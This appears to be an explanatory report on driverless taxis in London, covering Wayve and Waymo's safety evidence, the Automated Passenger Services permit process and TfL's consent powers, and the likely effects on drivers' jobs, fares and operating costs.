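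Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign was worried about cars entering cycle lanes to drop people off, and told the committee that companies must solve this before the cars are in full use (Jaffer, 2026, *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly meeting*). Brennan, a transport adviser writing about Westminster, asked how the cars would deal with cyclists "weaving" through queues. He still thought the cars were likely to be safer than human drivers (Highways News, *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety warning*).

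At the 24 June hearing, Khastgir discussed whether the cars detect everyone equally well, including children and people of different ethnicities. According to Open Council Network's summary, he said regulators knew about the problem and that training data must represent the people the cars will meet, including their clothing and hairstyles. In 2023, a team that included researchers from King's College London tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they detected adults about 20 per cent better than children. The detectors were research systems, not Wayve's or Waymo's, but an average crash rate could hide a similar gap.

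Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe, replied that sensors give the cars a 360-degree view and that the company's safety data is peer-reviewed and independently verified. The outside review is a good answer to the charge that the safety record is just marketing, but it doesn't show whether the record applies to London.

Sarah Gates, a vice-president at Wayve, said its vehicles go "far beyond" the careful and competent standard. She told the committee that tiredness, emotion, distraction or intoxication contributes to over 88 per cent of accidents, and that none of these will ever affect the cars.

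Software has the advantage that it cannot get drunk, but it can make mistakes that a sober person would not. Gates's figure also makes the British standard harder to meet, because careful and competent drivers aren't drunk or distracted either. If avoiding the lapse would have prevented all of those crashes, careful drivers would crash at only about 12 per cent of the average rate, and Waymo's 18 per cent would fail the test. Crashes usually have several causes, so the careful driver's rate must be higher than 12 per cent, but then removing human lapses would also prevent fewer crashes than Gates implied.

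### When a car gets stuck

A driverless car that meets something it cannot handle should slow down and stop, preferably out of traffic. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. In a narrow London street there may be nowhere to pull over, and stopping in the only lane can block a bus or an ambulance.

A driverless car can request help from remote staff. At Waymo, these staff see the car's camera footage and answer the software's queries, such as whether a road is closed. They can also suggest a path, but the software checks it against the car's sensors and still does the driving. City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* describes a car requesting confirmation at an emergency scene where a police officer has just arrived. If remote advice does not work, somebody has to go to the car and move it.

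Remote staff can help once a car has stopped, but the software has to avoid an imminent collision by itself. By the time a person has received the video, understood the scene and replied, the car may have travelled several metres.

Remote help can also run out when many cars need it at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally requests help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to handle. That would keep about eight people busy. If a power cut led each car to send ten requests an hour, the company would need about 167 people. A blackout in San Francisco caused this kind of problem in December 2025. Waymo's software could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but it sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. The surge in requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

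Something as simple as a passenger leaving a door open can also immobilise a car, according to The National. The paper also reported that the Metropolitan Police commissioner visited Waymo to seek reassurance about blue-light emergencies. A police officer can tell a human driver to reverse or mount the kerb, but has to get an empty car to respond to a gesture or find someone at the company who can help. Panigrahi of Waymo told City AM that sirens and light patterns vary between cities, so cars trained in America need training on London's.

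San Francisco's experience suggests the police are right to ask. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported that a federal lawmaker proposed standards in July 2026 to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency responders. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, later called for stronger state rules, arguing that two recent incidents had exposed gaps in how the cars operate during major emergencies and large public events. *Driverless cars in London* (2026), by the London Assembly's researchers, had already raised the question of emergency vehicles in January. The committee now wants operators, police and the other emergency services to work together much more closely.

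Wayve does not appear to have explained how it would handle any of this in London without safety operators. Its operators can immediately move a car that gets stuck, so the supervised service doesn't need remote staff like Waymo's. A driverless service would need trained remote staff, others who could reach a stranded car quickly, and a plan for connection failures. Uber owns and runs the fleet, so it would presumably have to provide some of these staff.

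### From American streets to London

McNamara, the black-cab leader, doubts that robotaxis would have an advantage on London's winding streets, which Fortune contrasts with the grids of San Francisco and Phoenix. O'Malley replies that central San Francisco is also dense, complicated and full of pedestrians and bicycles. Waymo's advantage is greatest for pedestrians and cyclists, which supports O'Malley's argument. But the exception in Austin suggests that a record may not transfer even between American cities.

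A less obvious problem is that British drivers are harder to beat. The United States has about one road death per 83 million miles, while Great Britain has about one per 200 million, so American roads are roughly two and a half times as deadly per mile. Suppose injury crashes differ by the same ratio, and Waymo's cars crash as often in Britain as in America:

| Analysis | Reduction against American drivers | Implied reduction against British drivers |
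|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 82% | 55% |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 68% | 21% |

The cars would still crash less often than the average British driver in both cases. But with a 21 per cent reduction, they would crash more often than the careful driver in the earlier example, who crashes 29 per cent less often than average.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Some of Waymo's crashes happen because American drivers run into its cars, and British drivers might do so less often. Deaths also depend heavily on speed and vehicle size, so injury crash rates may differ less between the two countries than death rates do. Even so, nobody should expect Waymo's cars to be "82 per cent safer" in London. Waymo's American record makes it likely that its cars could be safer than the average London driver, but it is weaker evidence that they would meet the British standard from their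 first day.

### From Waymo to Wayve

It is much harder to infer anything about Wayve from Waymo's record. Waymo's cars use lidar, maps and hand-written rules as well as learned software, and the company has spent years learning what goes wrong on driverless rides, which Wayve does not yet offer in London.

The history of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how risky this inference is. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and also used lidar, maps and remote staff. In September 2023, it reported 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

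California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Nobody could have predicted from Waymo's good record that Cruise's cars would do this. The problem had not shown up in Cruise's own collision rate either, because a million miles is too short a distance for many rare failures to occur. Companies need to test fallback manoeuvres such as pulling over as carefully as ordinary driving, even though pulling over is normally the cautious choice.

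Wayve would therefore need evidence about its own cars. Its website describes its "Safety 2.0 framework" as a new paradigm in the safety of autonomous vehicles. A framework sets out how a company intends to make its system safe, but it cannot replace a safety case. Wayve does not appear to have published a safety case for driverless rides in London.

Such a safety case would have to cover failures that the operators now handle. If a camera fails or the main brakes stop responding, the operator can stop the car. A driverless car needs backup systems that can do this on their own, and Wayve does not seem to have said whether its London Mustangs have them. The safety case would also have to show what the software does in the seconds after a mistake, because the operators currently step in before small errors can grow.

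Uber provides another check. Any autonomous vehicle on its network must meet all of its safety guidelines, according to Wayve's launch release. These are Uber's commercial requirements, not a legal standard, and neither company appears to have published an assessment of the London cars against them. Uber has good reason to be strict, because it owns the fleet and one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. But it also owns shares in Wayve and wants the service to grow, so its approval cannot replace an independent review.

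Gates may be right that Wayve's cars exceed the British standard, but the company has not made enough information public to establish it. Waymo has shown that a driverless service can be much safer than human drivers. That is a strong reason to let Wayve try to prove the same, but it is little evidence that Wayve has already done so.

### Incidents in London

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a Wayve car injuring anyone in London. Gates told the committee in June that the company had "never had a serious incident in the UK" since it began operating there in 2018. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* classes the licensing of Wayve's cars as a hazard because they could plausibly cause harm, but records no actual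 harm.

Waymo's test cars were involved in two reported incidents in 2026, both with a person driving. In April, one drove through police tape in Harlesden during an investigation into a double stabbing and narrowly missed a police car, according to the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026). On 27 June, another hit a motorcyclist at low speed while turning off the Old Kent Road. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance.

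Waymo told O'Malley that an employee had been driving at the time of the second crash. Many people who saw a photograph of the crash had taken it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. O'Malley understood that the software had been in control until the car stopped in traffic, when the employee took over, pulled out and hit the motorcycle. He sees the crash as another example of the danger of human driving. That is fair, but one crash cannot show that the software would have made the turn safely.

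The lack of reported injuries is mildly encouraging for Wayve, but operators were there to prevent them, and the term "serious incident" can exclude many lesser ones. Outsiders would learn more from near misses. Nick Reed, who advises the Department for Transport on science, supports calls to make companies report them, according to Self Driving Cars 360's *Driverless taxis could make the capital's traffic crisis worse as concerns widen*. He described a "massive asymmetry" between what the companies know about their technology and what regulators can see.

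## The permit for driverless rides and who should grant it

Uber and Wayve need an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit to take the safety operators out of the cars. Companies have been able to apply for one since 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and the regulations that supply its details came into force. When ministers laid the regulations before Parliament in April, Khastgir, the Warwick professor, called them "a landmark moment for the UK". He said in the University of Warwick's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) that they gave commercial self-driving services a clear legal route. Five months after applications opened, no company had formally applied for a permit to operate in London.

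A permit exempts a car from taxi, minicab and bus law while it carries passengers within the permit area. The minicab rule that requires a licensed driver in every Wayve car would then no longer apply. A separate agency decides whether the software can drive safely, so the permit does not certify this. TfL can veto a taxi-like service in London, but it cannot attach conditions to the permit or suspend it later. Much of the argument over who should be in charge is about what happens after TfL consents.

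### From first meeting to permit

A company starts by discussing its plans with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicles, and the DVSA, which already enforces standards for lorries and buses. The process then has five main steps, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the official guidance for applicants:

1. The VCA examines the car, its software and the company's safety case. It audits how the company develops and tests the system, and makes its own spot checks on roads, on test tracks and in simulation.
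2. If the car passes, the VCA issues a "vehicle special order". This exempts the car from rules that assume a driver, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended. The transport secretary can then add the car to the official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves.
3. The company applies to the DVSA for the APS permit. It must show that it has enough money and competent staff, and that it has plans for emergencies, disabled passengers and anyone who feels unsafe on board.
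4. The DVSA consults the emergency services and the authorities that manage the roads, and requests TfL's consent.
5. If TfL consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit.

The DVSA can assess the passenger service while the VCA is still assessing the car, according to DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*. Only TfL appears to have a deadline to respond, so nobody can calculate how long a whole application will take.

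The VCA's examination is probably the hardest part for Wayve. The software must do all the driving at least as safely as a careful and competent human, without anyone controlling or monitoring it. The VCA also checks whether a company's simulated tests are suitable for their purpose, so Wayve would have to defend its simulations as well as its driving on real roads. Remote staff may only advise the car, so a company cannot satisfy the scheme by moving the safety operator from the driver's seat to an office.

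Approval can come with limits, such as a list of streets or a ban on driving in snow. Lord Hendy, a transport minister who used to run TfL, told Parliament in February that cars would have to show they could "safely drive themselves at all times", according to Parallel Parliament's *Taxis* (2026). He presumably meant at all times within those limits.

Companies must also notify the VCA before they make certain changes to the car or its software. The VCA will decide case by case which changes require notice. Wayve improves its software by retraining it, so if most new versions required notice, it would be slower to fix the mistakes it finds.

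Once a car is on the official list, its insurer is liable for any accident the car causes while driving itself. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, adds that passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves. These rules would make it clearer who is to blame than the present arrangement does.

### TfL's six weeks

TfL has six weeks to answer the DVSA's request for consent. If it does not reply in that time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A refusal with reasons ends the application. The company has no specific statutory right of appeal, but it could use TfL's complaints procedures and could probably ask a court to review whether TfL acted lawfully.

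TfL must answer yes or no to the DVSA's formal request for consent. It cannot consent on condition that a company runs fewer cars or keeps them away from a busy junction. It has to obtain such changes beforehand, in informal talks that have no time limit. TfL sources said in July that these talks were under way, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

The Act also sets no criteria for the decision. The government suggests that local authorities consider how a service fits their policies, how many vehicles it will use, and what the cars will do between trips. The authorities do not need to judge whether the cars can drive safely.

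In London the main policy is the Mayor's Transport Strategy. It aims for 80 per cent of trips to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, and for traffic to fall by up to 15 per cent, according to CILT UK's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*. A large fleet of robotaxis could conflict with both targets, so TfL could easily find reasons to refuse one. A small fleet that took people in outer London to the station would be much easier to approve. Thomas Ableman, TfL's former director of strategy and innovation, told the transport committee that autonomous cars could contribute to the strategy with the right regulation.

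TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide whether to give consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee complained in October that TfL had given no publication date, and Wright reported in the middle of that month that TfL was still drafting the guidance. TfL does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. A general TfL paper lists five outcomes that TfL wants from self-driving services, but it is not guidance on consent.

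This is one of the few points on which the committee and the industry agree. techUK has called on TfL and the mayor to set clear expectations as early as possible. The delay is a problem for TfL too, because a refusal based on unpublished criteria would be harder to defend.

### Conditions, changes and withdrawal

A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). The department published a draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* and then announced only one change, which lets officials share more information with emergency responders.

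Each permit must specify the area, vehicles and period it covers, along with any conditions. As a condition of every permit, the company must publish reports on its service, including how it meets the needs of older and disabled passengers and keeps passengers safe.

Permit holders must also notify the government of any collision, serious safety defect or vehicle fire within 24 hours of learning about it. The same deadline applies to a dangerous event that hurt nobody but could reasonably have led to a crash. Regulators would get the near-miss reports that Nick Reed, the government's adviser, supports. The public might not see them, because ministers may release factual information about safety incidents if they think it is in the public interest, but the draft does not require them to. These rules do not apply to the 15 supervised Mustangs, which are outside the permit scheme.

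The DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw a permit on the transport secretary's behalf, even if the company objects. It can do so if the company breaks a permit condition, if there are serious safety concerns about a car, or if a car seriously or repeatedly disrupts traffic or unacceptably delays an emergency crew. It can also act when several cars commit the same or a similar traffic offence, even if each car does so only once, which suits a fleet whose cars all run the same software.

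Normally the DVSA must first explain what it intends to do and consider replies from the company and TfL. In urgent cases it can suspend the permit immediately and hear from them afterwards. A company that disagrees has 28 days to request a review, which the DVSA carries out itself.

Fines under the full national regime will become available only when it takes effect. Until then, police and councils can still penalise a driverless car for traffic offences in the usual way, for example by sending a penalty notice to its registered keeper.

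### Why the launch used a minicab licence

The Wayve cars have someone at the wheel partly because their minicab licence requires a driver. But Uber and Wayve chose that licence, and Uber had planned since 2025 to start with a person in the seat. The companies were not ready to tell a regulator that nobody needed to watch the road. The Next Web called the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical", which is incomplete.

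Uber and Wayve could in principle have used an APS permit for supervised rides. The Act covers passenger services in cars "being used for a trial" to develop autonomous vehicles, and the guidance for local authorities confirms that some of these services will have safety drivers. But the DVSA's online application is for services without a safety driver.

The same guidance allows minicab licensing as an alternative, though it warns that the older licences may be "difficult and cumbersome" to use. Uber was familiar with them, and only the cars still needed TfL's approval. The companies could start earning fares and collecting evidence without first going through the VCA's examination.

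The minicab licence does not bring them any closer to a permit in law. Records from the supervised rides could strengthen Wayve's safety case, but the company must still apply to the VCA and the DVSA from the beginning. If it succeeds, TfL will lose some of the powers it now has over the service:

| Decision | Supervised cars with minicab licences | Driverless cars with an APS permit |
|---|---|---|
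| Approving the service | TfL | DVSA, if TfL consents |
| Setting conditions | TfL | DVSA |
| Adding cars | TfL | DVSA, if TfL consents |
| Suspending the service in an emergency | TfL | DVSA |
| Responsibility for the driving | The safety operator | The companies and their insurer |

TfL therefore has more control over 15 cars with drivers in them than it would have over any number without.

### Where the companies stand

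The Next Web reported that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process for London by 4 September. On 15 October, Wright reported that none of the three groups preparing services had formally applied to the DVSA. Before the committee's report came out that month, techUK had referred to "pilot applications" already before TfL. techUK probably meant the informal talks, because TfL has no formal decision to make until the DVSA requests one.

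- Uber and Wayve have not said when they will apply for a permit.
- Waymo published a document called "Vision for London" in September, in which it said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". It had hoped to carry passengers without drivers by the end of 2026.
- Freenow and Baidu began testing in the borough of Brent on 28 July with safety operators on board. They have not said whether the public rides they plan for 2027 will be driverless, according to EconoTimes.

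No application appears to have been publicly announced between mid-October and early December. A company could be further along than this suggests, since it can spend months in talks with the VCA before applying. But none is likely to offer driverless rides to the public in London this year. Even if the DVSA had asked for TfL's consent on 5 December, TfL could have taken until 15 January to reply.

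Analysts have suggested that the first driverless rides will come in 2027 or 2028, which seems more realistic than Waymo's target. Uber and Wayve have not given a date. The timing depends largely on how long the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) takes to assess the cars, and it has not yet finished assessing any company's cars for London.

The full national regime, due in the second half of 2027, will divide responsibility between two kinds of company. One, presumably Wayve, will answer for how the car drives. The other, presumably Uber as the owner of the fleet, will deal with problems during journeys and look after the vehicles. Any company running driverless passenger services will probably then need an APS permit as well. The government brought the permits forward so that companies could start small before the full regime was ready.

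Andy Burnham's government does not seem to have changed the scheme or its timetable. Wright's remark that Burnham's team was uneasy about the pace is based on a Financial Times report, not a public statement. The Department for Transport still expects the pilots to support thousands of jobs and add billions of pounds to the economy by 2035. No application is pending, so the government would not need to announce a slowdown if it wanted one.

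### What London is asking for

Much of the committee's October report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, advises TfL on what to consider before consenting. The committee wants TfL's guidance to require the companies to provide clear plans for disabled access, passenger safety and dealing with the emergency services. It also wants the companies to share data and monitor how many miles their cars drive empty.

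In its most ambitious recommendation, the committee asks the government to change the law so that TfL can issue and withdraw APS permits and set limits on fleets once the full regime takes effect. It accepts the present arrangement as a temporary one for small trials.

The Guardian reported on 1 November that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had also been lobbying for more powers, according to EconoTimes. He raised the possibility of a cap on the number of cars because they might affect congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. He did not propose a figure or say when he wanted the powers. The committee of Assembly members who scrutinise him had asked for almost the same thing a few weeks earlier.

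### The case for the city

Robotaxis use the same kerbs and junctions as London's buses. Because TfL runs the bus network, it can see when a queue of empty cars outside a station is delaying passengers on three routes. The DVSA would have to learn about the delay from TfL, from complaints or from the company that owns the cars.

Accountability is the other main argument. Londoners elect the mayor, who chairs TfL, and will very likely blame him if driverless cars block their streets. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". It is unreasonable to hold the mayor responsible for a service he cannot stop.

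Calderato's account is slightly too bleak. When a company wants to add cars to its permit, the DVSA must request TfL's consent again, with the same six-week limit. TfL could therefore agree to a fleet of 50 and refuse the next 500, effectively capping that company's fleet. This works only if the permit states the number of cars. The Act allows a permit to describe the type of vehicle instead of listing individual cars, and a permit for "Ford Mustang Mach-Es" without a number might let the fleet grow without further consent from TfL.

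TfL can also make some promises enforceable. Under the draft regulations, the DVSA can act if a company fails to do something important that it said in its application it expected to do. Wright is right that it is unclear how anyone would enforce conditions that TfL negotiates. TfL should therefore insist that a company put its promises in the application itself, because promises made only in meetings might not count.

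Neither method helps much in an emergency. If robotaxis start blocking ambulances on a Friday night, TfL can only contact the DVSA and hope officials there agree it is urgent. One local authority made this complaint when the government consulted on the permits in 2025, and wanted councils and the police to be able to stop a service immediately.

### The case for one national system

Developers told the government in the same consultation that they needed uniform rules. One said it was "not feasible to design vehicles or software stacks for each city". Several worried that local authorities would try to repeat safety tests that national experts had already done. techUK also warns against "fragmented local variation".

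This is a strong argument for having the VCA decide whether a car can drive safely. Few local authorities could examine a neural network, and a car that is safe enough for Leeds should not need a second examination for London. But the committee wants TfL to control permits and fleet sizes, which is a separate question from whether the car drives safely. Wayve would not have to change its software if London allowed it 300 cars instead of 3,000, for example.

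A better objection is that if TfL gets these powers, other cities will want them too. England has more than 200 authorities that license taxis, and a company could then face different conditions, forms and deadlines in each. Investors would find it harder to predict how many cars a company could run, and a cap might also protect whichever companies arrived first.

It is harder to judge whether TfL slows the process. People in the industry have blamed it for delays, partly because it has not published its guidance. But no application has reached the point at which TfL could refuse it, so there is no record yet of a local veto stopping a service. The six-week limit and the rule on silence already prevent TfL from blocking a service by not responding to an application.

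Neither TfL nor the government would be neutral in judging permit applications. TfL depends on fares from buses and the Underground, which it could lose to robotaxis. Ministers have promised jobs and investment from the industry they would be regulating. The government does not yet charge companies to apply for permits. Of the 17 local authorities that answered a question about this, 12 disagreed with it, mostly because they would have to pay for their part of the work.

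### The government's answer

The Department for Transport responds that London already has a say. Officials described TfL's consent as the way "to ensure services reflect local priorities". In a letter to the committee on 23 June, the department wrote that TfL and the boroughs would "consider local impacts and suitability", according to the London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026). The boroughs' role is weaker than this implies, because the DVSA only has to consult them. When the local authority complained that it could not suspend a permit, the department kept its plan and called it "a balanced framework".

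This answer is reasonable for the day a service starts, because TfL can veto the permit and a company that ignores London's priorities will probably not get one. It works poorly for the following year, when the cars may behave differently from how the application described and TfL can only write to the DVSA.

A smaller change than the committee's would deal with much of this. The VCA could keep approving the cars and the DVSA issuing the permits, but TfL would gain the power to suspend a service for a few days if it caused serious danger or disruption. The DVSA would then decide whether to continue the suspension. This would not let Khan cap the total number of robotaxis, but TfL can already limit each company's fleet if it is careful about what it consents to.

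Companies would also need protection. Several consultation respondents objected that the DVSA reviews its own decisions, whereas minicab operators can appeal to a magistrates' court. The government considers an internal review enough for the first small services. Relying on one would be hard to defend once a suspension could take hundreds of cars off the road, whoever ordered it.

Wright thinks the committee's case should appeal to Burnham, who has long argued for moving power out of Whitehall. As mayor of Greater Manchester, Burnham brought the region's buses under local control. In March 2026, Greater Manchester's transport authority was the only one besides TfL with a veto over driverless bus services in its area. As prime minister, Burnham does not appear to have said whether London should have similar control over driverless taxis.

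## Effects on drivers' jobs, fares, traffic and disabled passengers

The supervised service probably creates more work for drivers than it takes away, because each car needs a licensed driver on board and 15 cars cannot take much business from the 45,000 other drivers on Uber's app. Large driverless fleets would take work from drivers. The effects would be greater in London than anywhere else in Britain, because the city has about a third of the country's licensed taxi and minicab drivers, according to the London Assembly.

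### Who is most exposed

Only black cabs can pick up passengers who hail them in the street or wait at a rank. To earn that right across London, drivers must pass the Knowledge. They learn 320 set routes, and the streets and landmarks around them, within six miles of Charing Cross. They then recite routes from memory in a series of oral exams. Most people take three or four years to pass. Minicab drivers take much shorter tests, but can accept only advance bookings, which now come mostly through apps.

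A robotaxi on Uber's app competes most directly with minicabs. Black-cab drivers have some protection, because no company has proposed robotaxis that people can hail on the street. But many black-cab drivers also take bookings through apps, and one of those apps, Freenow, is preparing to offer Baidu's robotaxis.

Satellite navigation and cheap minicabs had already reduced the commercial value of the Knowledge, and the black-cab trade was shrinking long before robotaxis arrived. Minicab drivers will probably lose work to robotaxis sooner than black-cab drivers, and many would still owe money on their cars. Black-cab drivers would lose the benefit of several years spent learning the Knowledge, which has little use in any other job.

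### Where the 38,000 jobs come from

To promote its driverless pilots, the government predicted that the industry could create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the British economy by 2035. *Driving innovation* (2025), the press release that announced the pilots, gives no source for either number and does not mention job losses.

Both numbers almost certainly come from Connected Places Catapult's *Market Summary for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 forecast by a government-backed innovation centre. In its central scenario, 23,400 people in Britain would work directly on self-driving technology by 2035 and another 14,600 in the supply chain, for a total of 38,000. In the same scenario, the British market would be worth £41.7 billion.

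These would be jobs making software, sensors and other equipment, mostly for private cars. The Catapult also forecast 49,000 jobs building the vehicles, but expected those to replace jobs building conventional cars, so ministers were right to leave them out. However, the forecast excludes any fall in demand for conventional taxi services, so the 38,000 is not a net figure for the country, and Wolmar, the sceptical transport journalist, is right that it ignores drivers.

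The £42 billion figure is more misleading because it is the value of all the self-driving vehicles sold in Britain, including the ordinary parts of each car and many imports. The Connected Places Catapult estimated that British manufacturing would add about £9 billion in value, much of it from building cars that replace other cars.

Sales are also behind the forecast, which put British sales of vehicles at Level 3 or above at £1.5 billion in 2025. Level 3 cars were still not available in the country in January 2026, according to the London Assembly's researchers. Even the original forecast ranged from 8,000 to 53,800 direct technology jobs in 2035, depending on how quickly people bought the cars.

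*Britain in the fast lane for self driving vehicles*, from the carmakers' trade association SMMT, gives a larger estimate of 342,000 jobs by 2040. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026) cites a warning that driverless services could threaten the livelihoods of more than 380,000 licensed drivers across the country. That figure covers everyone in the trade and is not a forecast of job losses. If robotaxis replaced one in ten of these drivers, the losses would cancel out the government's 38,000 jobs, and few of the drivers who lost work would be qualified for software jobs.

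### What has happened to American drivers

Waymo provided about a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing trips in 2025, more than Lyft, according to unofficial estimates. If robotaxis quickly ruin human drivers' trade, San Francisco should be among the first places where this happens.

The best data come from Gridwise, which tracks American drivers' earnings. In January, Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported on five cities with robotaxis: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Drivers there completed 5.3 per cent fewer trips per hour in late 2025 than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 per cent fewer nationwide. Gross hourly pay fell in three of the five cities but rose nationwide. In *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy*, Quartz took the findings as a sign that drivers were "already feeling the squeeze".

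The effect on drivers was fairly small. With the extra fall of 2.7 percentage points, a driver who normally completes two trips an hour would lose one trip in about 18 hours of work.

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* gives newer figures, up to the second quarter of 2026. Over two years, Uber and Lyft's typical share of the fare fell by 17.6 per cent in the five cities but rose by 6.9 per cent nationwide. In San Francisco, the platforms' typical fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Passengers paid the same as before, and drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter.

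The most likely explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up some of their own income to keep drivers and customers from leaving. But Gridwise cautions that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from that of other changes in these cities. The average could also have risen because part-time drivers quit, leaving those who work longer hours. The figures exclude drivers who have left the trade.

Drivers in Los Angeles seem to have done worse. According to Gridwise's data, the platforms' share of the fare fell by only 3.3 per cent there, and drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). In Atlanta the platforms' share fell much further, but a drivers' union still blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

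Atlanta may be a better guide than San Francisco to how robotaxis will affect Uber's drivers in London. Waymo competes with Uber in San Francisco, so Uber has good reason to pay its drivers well. In Atlanta, Waymo launched through Uber's app. Uber is even more closely involved in London, where it owns the robotaxis and takes a fee from the drivers they might replace. It still needs those drivers at busy times, and competition from Waymo could push it to treat them better.

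### Who would pay for a transition

The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to seek a fair transition for private hire drivers, and funding for it. The GMB union wants planning to begin before driverless cars arrive. At the committee's hearing on 24 June, someone raised the possibility of robotaxi companies contributing to a retraining fund, according to Open Council Network.

In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet of just over 3,000 cars gave about 500,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 24 a day for each car. A driver who completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week gives 80 rides, so one Waymo car gives about as many rides as two full-time drivers.

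If London had 1,000 driverless cars working at that rate, they would do the work of roughly 2,000 drivers and give almost 8.8 million rides a year. A levy of 10p a ride would raise about £880,000, enough to retrain 175 people at £5,000 each. A levy of £1 would retrain about 1,750. The £5,000 figure is invented, but a token levy would clearly not cover retraining for 2,000 drivers.

TaxiPoint reports that Sadiq Khan, the mayor, says his AI and Jobs Taskforce, chaired by Martha Lane Fox, is considering the effect on drivers. An Assembly member had urged him to make sure the taskforce covered this kind of automation, or to set up a separate group to write a "safeguarding plan" (Highways News' *Robotaxis*). Neither the taskforce nor TfL appears to have published a plan for drivers by early December 2026.

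The companies reply that robotaxis will add to the supply of rides at first and that fleets will need maintenance and remote support staff. Danny O'Gorman of Freenow described a hybrid service in which robotaxis fill gaps at busy times. That is plausible for the first few years, but the new jobs are less likely to match the old ones eventually, because the main commercial reason to remove the driver is to pay for less labour.

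### What a driver costs

The London trial cannot show how much money a driverless service would save, because Uber and Wayve are paying for self-driving equipment and a driver as well. Neither company has published its costs. A rough calculation for one car is still possible, with these assumptions:

- The car drives 100 miles in ten hours every day.
- It costs £60,000 with its sensors and computer, and lasts five years.
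- A safety operator costs £20 an hour. This is roughly the London Living Wage at the time of the launch, £14.80, plus holiday pay, pension and national insurance.
- Without an operator, one remote or roadside worker, also costing £20 an hour, looks after 20 cars.
- The car is empty for 40 per cent of its miles. Alejandro Henao and Wesley Marshall measured 41 per cent in *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (2019), for which Henao drove passengers around Denver for Uber and Lyft.

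| Cost per mile | With an operator | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Car | £0.33 | £0.33 |
| Electricity | £0.10 | £0.10 |
| Insurance and repairs | £0.25 | £0.25 |
| Cleaning, charging and depot | £0.20 | £0.20 |
| Safety operator | £2.00 | – |
| Remote and roadside staff | – | £0.10 |
| **Total for every mile driven** | **£2.88** | **£0.98** |
| **Total for every mile with a passenger** | **£4.80** | **£1.63** |

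The figures for electricity, insurance, repairs and cleaning are also assumptions. Wayve's software fee, Uber's overheads and VAT would come on top.

On these figures, a three-mile ride costs £14.40 with an operator and £4.90 without one. Removing the operator saves about £69,000 per car per year, which is more than the price of the car. Even on fairly pessimistic assumptions, where backup systems raised the price of the car to £100,000 and each remote worker looked after only five cars, the driverless cost would rise to about £1.50 per mile driven, still little more than half the supervised cost.

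Running 15 cars without drivers would save about £1 million a year, but keeping just three remote staff on duty around the clock would use up half of that. The companies therefore need a large fleet as well as driverless cars, so any limit on fleet size is commercially important.

The example also implies fewer jobs per car once the cars are driverless. If most of the cleaning, charging and depot cost is wages, the operator would spend about £220 a day on labour for a supervised car and only about £30 for a driverless one.

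### Whether passengers would pay less

American drivers' gross pay averaged $15.78 a trip in the second quarter of 2026, and Uber's average fee was $5.30, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*. Drivers therefore receive about three quarters of the total, but they pay for the car, fuel and often cleaning. A company that replaces them takes on those costs, so it cannot cut fares by three quarters.

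Owning the cars also means paying for them when demand is low, which a platform that relies on drivers does not have to do. Platforms such as Uber and Lyft are still more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). Uber gives up part of that advantage in London by owning the fleet.

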